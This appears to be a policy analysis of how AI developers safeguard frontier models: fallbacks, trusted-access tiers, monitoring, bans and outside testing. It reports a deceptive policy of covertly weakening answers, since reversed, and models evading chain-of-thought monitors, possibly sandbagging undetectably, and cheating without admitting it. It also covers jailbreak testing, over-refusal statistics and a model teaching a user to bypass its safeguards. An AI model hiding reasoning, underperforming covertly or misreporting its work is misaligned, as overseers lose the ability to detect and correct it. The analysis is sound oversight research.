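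With Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for its cyber safeguards because the model's cyber abilities had increased. Anthropic reported that these safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, its less restricted model.

### What a fallback does

At launch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. For businesses that connect their software to the model directly, a flagged request stops by default, and the response identifies the classifier that declined it. Anthropic doesn't charge for a request refused before any output. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's guide for these customers, explains how to have another Claude model answer instead. A business that hasn't set up this fallback may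 therefore leave its own users with only a refusal, even though it had no say in which requests Anthropic chose to block.

The protection a fallback gives depends on how much less capable the fallback model is. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On CyberGym, where the task is to reproduce known flaws from a description, the model without safeguards scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of the ability to write exploits but very little of the ability to reproduce known flaws. Anthropic appropriately limits its conclusion to Fable 5 giving no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. It does not claim that a flagged user gets no useful help.

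The weaker model also gets stronger over time, because Anthropic's apps fall back to the most recent Opus model. By August, the biology requests were going to Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, but it has to establish something similar for each new fallback.

A fallback model makes a wide safety margin less disruptive, because a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This helped Anthropic release Fable 5 with a biology classifier that it knew was far too broad. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months.

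Anthropic at first treated frontier AI development differently from other restricted subjects. When Fable 5 detected such work, for example building the infrastructure to train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the policy appeared in one paragraph of a 319-page document and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours of the release. By the next day Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. These requests now fall back to an Opus model, as requests on the other restricted subjects do.

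The hidden version was worse than a refusal, even though it affected only 0.03% of traffic. Someone who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may build on it or conclude that their own idea was bad, whereas after a refusal they could use another tool.

### The cost of blocking legitimate work

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. The remaining share, under 5%, isn't a false-positive rate, because it includes correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones. If 5% of sessions fall back and one in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier example, then at least 499 of every 500 sessions with a fallback belong to harmless users. The rate also varies with the user's work. In June, a biologist would have met fallbacks constantly, while a lawyer drafting contracts might never have met one.

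Independent testers had the same problem. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives results from Agents' Last Exam, on which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks diverted to it, and the overall rate was 22.0%. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8, roughly three times the share of ordinary sessions with a fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A drop that large suggests that the testers counted blocked questions as wrong, since a capable fallback model would have got many of them right. Testing without the classifiers wouldn't solve the problem, because it would measure a model that the public can't use.

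In a more serious case in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. In an account quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the company said the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model, on its own machines.

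The account doesn't name the providers, so it isn't evidence against Fable 5 or any other particular model, but it does show why this kind of mistake is hard to avoid. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, but attack logs are full of material that a classifier learns to associate with attackers. A request may state its harmless purpose in one sentence, followed by thousands of hostile commands. Willison had a milder problem when Fable 5 passed the proofreading of the article about the incident to a less capable model, even though Anthropic also lists cyber news as benign.

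Willison suspects that restrictions like these may make people less safe, since attackers can use open models that have no such limits. The argument is strong for tasks that open models already do well, because blocking them hinders defenders but barely hinders attackers. It is weaker for abilities that only the most restricted models have, because attackers can't get those from open models. Anthropic's distinction between flaws that other models can find and flaws that they can't follows the same logic, but the safety margin makes the distinction less clear.

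Astra's stricter safeguards also blocked some legitimate work. In OpenAI's biology refusal test, unsafe responses to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with Astra, but wrongful refusals of benign requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports fewer unnecessary refusals across its general safety tests. In cybersecurity, the ordinary version of Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is dangerous, compared with 92% for a version offered to vetted users. OpenAI warned before the release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

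### Who answers for the threshold

Governments, customers and outside testers can press for changes, but the developer sets the classifier's threshold. It decides which subjects to cover, how wide a safety margin to leave and which model answers blocked requests. The same decision can therefore lead to both missed attacks and blocked defenders. A developer that takes credit for the extra attacks a stricter classifier catches is also responsible for the extra legitimate work it blocks.

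Developers have a reason to block too much, because a government can punish them more severely for missing a harmful request than a customer can for refusing a harmless one. After the bypass reported in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. A customer whose harmless request fails can complain or go elsewhere, and is less likely to do so when a fallback model makes the mistake less annoying. Commercial pressure pushes developers to block less, and probably helps explain why Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier so soon. But that pressure mostly protects large groups of paying customers, and does less for a company that needs help once, in the middle of an attack.

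It also does little for someone whose account OpenAI has wrongly judged risky. Unless OpenAI explains the change, that person will see only that the model refuses more than it used to. OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool" and may restrict valuable defensive work. Its answer is to expand the programmes that give verified defenders wider access, which helps people who can qualify.

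The reversal on hidden limits shows that public criticism can hold a developer to account within a day, even without a regulator. The criticism worked because Anthropic had disclosed the practice and critics could understand the objection without data. A threshold is harder to dispute in public. Anthropic's most prominent figures are the 95% of sessions without a fallback, the 85% fall in biology fallbacks and the 99% block rate for one reported technique. Each measures something different, and together they don't give the miss rate and false-positive rate for one classifier at one setting.

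OpenAI's system card comes closer by including an outside test of Astra with safeguards on, run by the nonprofit SecureBio. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With both pairs of figures, people outside the company can at least ask OpenAI why it considered the extra refusals worth blocking more harmless requests.

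## Access rules and vetted users

When Fable 5 blocks a security tester's login-page request, the tester needs some way to prove who they are. Developers therefore run trusted access programmes, which vet users and give those who pass a version of the model with some safeguards lifted.

### From invitations to applications

Anthropic chose the first users itself. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, for defensive work. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too (Fortune, 2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 others, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

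Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any of the partners' code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new partners, so outsiders can't check how it applied the criterion of catastrophic harm. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

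When places are limited, it makes sense to choose partners whose software is widely used, because fixing one flaw protects everyone who runs the program. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 need them, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand of them.

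OpenAI earlier relied on applications for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams if they passed verification checks. In August it split the programme, now part of its Daybreak cybersecurity products, into a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for more offensive work. It was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, which it released first to vetted Daybreak participants. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that other users were frustrated, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon.

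Anthropic's application scheme at first covered only its less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, Anthropic extended it to Mythos, divided it into three tiers, and began moving Glasswing members into the highest tier without a new review. The same month, Google gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Who reviews the applicant |
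| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Anthropic |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Anthropic, with the US government |
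| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | OpenAI |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled research on flaws | OpenAI |

Access for biologists developed more slowly. By August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme that it was building with the US government, but it didn't say how many. By November researchers could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic had planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for these users and leave the cyber safeguards on, while its cyber programme does the reverse. A stolen account should then give access to only one dangerous subject. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is for select institutions that already have service agreements with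 OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

### What an applicant has to prove

Suppose the tester works for a small firm that clients hire to break into their systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires an administrator to apply on behalf of the whole firm, giving its legal name, address and registration number along with their own government photo ID. The firm must also describe its work and declare that it has certain security measures in place. Defense Access requires nothing further, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it within two days.

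The firm needs Red Team Access to write exploits, and must provide more evidence to get it. An established firm can show a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither must be at least a year old, advertise its testing services publicly, employ two testers with offensive security certificates and produce a recent contract, report or client reference. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval. An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do in the tier below.

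An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gives reasons for turning organisations away. These include Anthropic being unable to confirm what an applicant does, and the risk that somebody could legally compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest firm could fail on either of the last two grounds.

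In OpenAI's process for businesses, the verification company Persona first does an identity check, and OpenAI then reviews whether the applicant is suitable. OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

This evidence helps to show that the firm does real security work, but not that the owner of the next system it tests has agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It can't check every approval as requests arrive, so the vetted user has to make sure that each attack is authorised.

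Approval also limits whom the firm may serve. By default it covers only independent research and work on the firm's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval. It may then give clients finished reports, but clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. OpenAI likewise bars Daybreak users from reselling access or building it into products for customers. It runs a separate scheme for security companies, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, in which the partner's customers do not get access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

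Vetting doesn't remove every refusal. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced cyber requests in a test with its ordinary safeguards and only 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Blue removed the system's outer checks but not the model's own refusals. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for Red users, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. Anthropic instead keeps the same model and adjusts the safeguards around it.

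OpenAI built the test from the riskiest kinds of request, so the 2.0% doesn't mean that Blue is useless. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. GPT-5.5 refused to help an unverified user turn a published flaw into a working exploit for testing, but it helped a verified user do so. It still declined to run the exploit against a live website, while the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do that.

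### What the customer takes on

Once a developer has lifted a classifier for a firm, an attacker no longer needs a jailbreak and may need only a stolen login or a corrupt employee. The safety of the release then depends partly on how well hundreds of outside organisations protect their passwords, and both developers have made that protection a condition of access.

Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier and will require phishing-resistant logins. Customers in the higher tiers must also run background checks, use devices they control and restrict outgoing network connections. Each customer may give Red Team Access to no more than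 75 people and Specialized Access to no more than 25. If a customer using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, it loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key and may withdraw approval from anyone who stops meeting this requirement. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations in the Red tier must enforce single sign-on, so that one managed login controls access. OpenAI also advises customers to run its cyber models in closed environments without open internet access, because a model with fewer safeguards might take a harmful action that nobody requested. Customers therefore take on some responsibility for containing the model as well as for supervising their staff.

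Developers can enforce some of these duties through account settings. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic accepts the customer's declaration. If the declaration is false, Anthropic has a clear reason to remove the customer after a leak, but the declaration itself doesn't prevent the leak.

Anthropic's data retention rule also applies in the programme by default, but organisations that already had an exemption keep it when they use the less restricted models for internal work. For those customers, Anthropic has removed a classifier and also has less retained data to use in an investigation if something goes wrong. It may narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion for activity that breaks its policies, but only if it detects that activity.

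The published terms place much of the liability for a leak on the customer. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all activity under their accounts and requires them to report unauthorised access immediately. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, business customers must pay Anthropic's legal costs and any damages when third parties sue over use that breaks the rules. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud also made them responsible for securing their accounts and promptly reporting intruders.

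Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* further limit its liability for services it offers as previews, providing no indemnity and capping liability at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. The terms don't mention Mythos Preview by name, and a Glasswing partner may have negotiated its own contract.

If a thief used a vetted bank's login to break into a hospital's computer systems, terms like these would favour Anthropic over the bank, though the bank could argue that the attack was not its own use of the service. The hospital never agreed to those terms, so a liability cap that the bank accepted wouldn't by itself limit the hospital's claim.

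### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

The leak that became public in April 2026 came through one of Anthropic's suppliers. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

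Fortune (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group got in without a jailbreak by using that member's access and guessing where the model was located. It based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. The vendor's controls had apparently failed, but Anthropic had chosen to give the vendor access to the model, and the model's predictable location was a weakness on Anthropic's side.

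None of these accounts suggests that Anthropic noticed the group's access before the journalists did. Its statement refers only to "a report", and Bloomberg found that the group still had access. The members reportedly avoided hacking, which may have made them harder to spot, because a monitor that looks for cyberattacks is unlikely to flag ordinary use. A more hostile group could have had the same two weeks of access.

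In June, Anthropic said that each new Glasswing partner would have to meet its security requirements before receiving access. That guards against careless partners, but the April group got in through an Anthropic contractor. Unless a developer applies equally strict rules to its contractors, an attacker can go through them instead of a vetted customer.

### Who gets left out

Vetting is meant to give defenders a head start. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Trusted organisations could find and repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. But a defender who spends those months waiting for approval gets no head start and will still face the same attackers.

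Many defenders felt excluded. The security practitioner Helton (2026) complained in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic's new safeguards had blocked a question about configuration options in a common programming tool, while the strongest model went to "hand-selected" users. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that by August many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

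The newer tiers partly address this complaint, since an independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. But a freelance tester, however skilled, can't apply for the higher tiers of either programme, and someone who starts a testing firm may have to wait a year to qualify for Anthropic's. The reason is that a person working alone has no colleagues who might notice misuse, but the rule still favours established firms over new competitors.

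Even a two-day review is too long for a company already under attack. Hugging Face would have needed approval before its break-in, but an organisation that has never had a serious incident may see no reason to apply.

Developers also try to reach smaller defenders through other companies' products. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a user can steer the model. A user who receives only a suggested patch has much less control. Anthropic therefore made Mythos 5 available inside its own code scanner, began working with security companies to build the model into their tools, and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. This could help a small hospital that would never qualify for Red Team Access, but the hospital could use the model only for tasks the product's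 maker had planned for, and it would depend on that company's prices and judgement.

Applicants have little power to challenge a refusal. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak also isn't available in every region. OpenAI once found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologised, but the users had to apply again under the current rules with no promise of approval. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it also judges the new application.

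The Next Web observed in its coverage of GPT-5.6-Cyber that OpenAI's published risk framework "governs capability" but not who gets access. A developer can therefore follow its own safety policy in full and still choose its users unfairly.

Involving the government gives a public authority a say in who gets access, but it doesn't necessarily make the choice fairer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, after the export controls of June 2026 the company first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. An electricity company in another country that wants Specialized Access now has to satisfy both Anthropic and the US government, and if it is refused, it may never learn which of them objected.

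## Monitoring and response after release

Refusals, classifiers and access rules all work before a user has the answer. If the attacker in the hospital example gets past them, the developer can still respond the next day. Someone has to notice the exchange in the company's records, understand what it was for, close the account, repair the classifier, and warn the hospital and anyone else outside the company who may be in danger. A developer can do some of these things and still fail at others.

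### Thirty days of records

Some misuse is invisible in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one works. A classifier that judges requests one at a time can't connect them, but anyone searching stored traffic would find the nearly identical prompts. Anthropic says large espionage and extortion campaigns can also be seen only by looking across many requests.

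The 30-day retention rule for the Fable and Mythos models makes such searches possible. Automated systems search the records for harmful content. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs them for a safety investigation or must keep them by law. If an attacker works slowly over several months and nothing in the first month raises a flag, the records of the early activity may be deleted before the attack is detected.

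The rule affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned corporate clients that using the new models would override their zero data retention agreements, with no way to opt out. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Microsoft restricted internal use, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing confidential data would break privacy rules.

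Forrester also suggested that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility", because a White House order had set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government. The link is weak, since that scheme covers models, not customers' conversations. A court order for the stored records, or their theft, is a more realistic worry. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that retention had "real costs" with customers.

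### Moving the records to the customer

Anthropic gave way in less than three months, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September 2026. This lets a business keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen logins, but they send any flags to the customer. Anthropic promises in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that none of its employees has to review them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

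Under this arrangement, Anthropic's systems still flag possible misuse, but the customer has to interpret the flags and decide what to do. This works well if someone has stolen a bank's login, because the bank knows what its employees should be doing and wants to stop the thief. It works badly if the customer, or the employee who receives the flags, is misusing the model. An attacker who works through several companies at once could also go unnoticed. Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse spreads across many accounts, but it doesn't explain in its announcement whether its systems can compare different customers' accounts.

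Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* specifies that live classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to them, and that Anthropic may withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse. However, the September announcement also reported that some recent misuse involved stolen business logins, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The exemption therefore temporarily weakens Anthropic's protection against this kind of misuse.

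The arrangement is different for customers who use Fable 5.1 through Amazon's Bedrock service. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement, says that Amazon keeps their prompts and the model's answers for human safety review and doesn't have to share them with Anthropic. An Amazon employee might therefore be the first person to recognise a new attack on Anthropic's model.

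### Watching the model as well as the user

A model that runs commands can also do damage that no user asked for. OpenAI therefore monitors all customer traffic in which GPT-6 Astra uses a tool, such as a browser or a command line. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions, and automatically stop anything that may be unauthorised. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

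If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may get a chance to review the action before the task continues. A ChatGPT user knows what they wanted, but may not understand the command and has an obvious reason to approve it. In the API, the task stops and the business using it gets no chance to review the action. If Astra stops halfway through moving a company's database overnight, the deployer's software has to handle the unfinished job, and somebody must have planned for that.

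Quick detection doesn't guarantee a quick response. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an internal OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't end the run for another two and a half hours.

The monitor also depends on what Astra writes down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

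The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

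Much of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told a model to hide something, so it doesn't show how often models do so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol does. The findings matter more for monitoring Astra's own behaviour than for detecting human attackers, because attackers' prompts stay in the records even if the model writes little about them. Still, the absence of an alarm is now weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

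Asking a model what it did is not a substitute for monitoring it. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating on tasks attempted it, and the models didn't reliably admit it afterwards. Rein, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, points out that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. He wants developers to protect their logging systems as carefully as other critical security infrastructure, before models learn to tamper with them.

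### Bans and repairs

The simplest response to confirmed misuse is to ban the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for threats of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers assess it in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. If they find a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account and may ban the person's other accounts. The user can appeal the decision.

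Bans do little against people who can easily open new accounts. Companies engaged in distillation often use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic responded by changing the product so that new API accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while preserving the transcript of Claude's thinking. Distillers had used this combination to extract that thinking. To avoid disrupting customers' software, Anthropic exempted existing accounts until later model releases, so distillers who already had accounts could continue until then.

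Safeguards also need repair after a new jailbreak, because banning the person who found it doesn't stop anyone they have shared it with. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate new findings and is working with other companies on a common system for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Bug bounties pay outsiders to report weaknesses, but they are no incentive for people who can earn more by using a jailbreak. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that more than 1,000 hours of bounty work and other testing on Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak.

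Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found so that others can look for the same methods. These reports help only if they contain enough detail. Anthropic's September announcement mentioned fraud, stolen business logins and cyberattacks in which AI agents acted destructively on their own, but it gave no numbers and described no particular case, so another company's security team could do little with it.

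### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Within two weeks, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both banning it and referring it to the police. OpenAI banned the account, but it did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral.

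OpenAI had therefore noticed the danger signs and acted on them, but it told nobody. The company and the province of British Columbia disagree about whether it understood them. OpenAI told CP24 (2026) that staff considered a referral and decided that the conversations didn't warrant one. British Columbia sued the company in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the reviewers recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders refused. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the reviewers understood the danger and the failure lies with the people who overruled them. If OpenAI's account is correct instead, the main question is whether its threshold for a referral was reasonable.

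The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting returning offenders missed it, and the company found it only after her name became public. Banning someone without warning anyone can be counterproductive, because the developer may lose sight of a person who has just alarmed its reviewers.

OpenAI had a reason for caution. According to SeekYourSounds, OpenAI argued that reporting people too readily can cause distress, for example when police turn up at a user's home. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so one mistaken referral for every 100,000 users would mean thousands of such visits.

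Canadian ministers left a meeting with OpenAI in late February disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In it, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The letter also described looser criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

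The formal standard is still an "imminent and credible" risk, so the change is in how much evidence reviewers need. OpenAI didn't say in its April description of the procedure how many cases it refers, so outsiders can't tell how much its practice has changed.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had also started revising its criteria months before the attack. Either the new criteria were not yet in force on February 10, or nobody had applied them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. In March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. That was sensible, because the looser criteria would not affect old cases unless someone reviewed them again.

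OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. OpenAI gave information to the police after the attack but refused to give the provincial government the attacker's conversations. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* allows disclosure to authorities only through valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The policy protects users from informal requests by officials, but it also left the province unable to judge the June decision for itself.

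In September a journalist made some of the conversations public. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports the journalist's finding that ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. If that is correct, the model's refusals had also failed, and the public learned of this from a journalist seven months after the attack.

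OpenAI has published its rules for alerting the police, but victims of a cyberattack have less to rely on. If a thief attacks a hospital with a login stolen from a bank, Anthropic's new system for businesses sends the flag to the bank, which can cancel the login. The hospital may not be an Anthropic customer, and the announcement doesn't commit either company to warning it. Unless the law sets a deadline for reporting, the hospital's warning depends on the goodwill of the two companies, and each might assume the other has already warned it.

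## External evaluators

Most of the evidence that safeguards work comes from the company selling the model. External evaluators are the main check on that evidence. They range from government institutes to freelance hackers, and nearly all need the developer's permission to do their work. The value of their results depends on what they tested, whether the safeguards were on, how long they had and what the developer let them publish.

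### Capability, safeguards and reasoning

External evaluators test what a model can do separately from whether its safeguards hold, because the risk depends on both. A model that can break into a hospital's network may still be safe to sell if nobody can get past its classifiers, and a weak classifier matters little on a model that can't hack. Evaluators may also read a company's safety case and judge whether the evidence supports it. A good result on one of these three assessments is not evidence about the other two.

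Capability tests usually run with the safeguards off, because evaluators can't measure skill from a blocked request. UK AISI reported such a test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models took over a simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded against it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result still supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. It doesn't show how often customers could get such help, because they have to get past the safeguards.

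Evaluators test safeguards with the safeguards switched on. Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Neither they nor the bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic also reported in the launch announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing window.

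A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak offers only limited reassurance. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate, and need 334 hours on average to find one, there is still a 5% chance that they find none in 1,000 hours. At the usual 95% confidence level, the bounty therefore can't rule out that ten equally skilled people working full time would need less than a week on average to find one. UK AISI's quick progress also suggests that experts find more per hour than other testers, so total hours are a poor measure of how thorough a test was.

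The outside testers of GPT-6 Astra included the security companies Irregular and Gray Swan. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In biology, SecureBio found a 17.1% rate of missed refusals with safeguards on, while OpenAI's own test of the most severe requests found 0.2% of responses unsafe. The two tests used different requests, and SecureBio's may have included milder ones. Neither result disproves the other, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression of the model.

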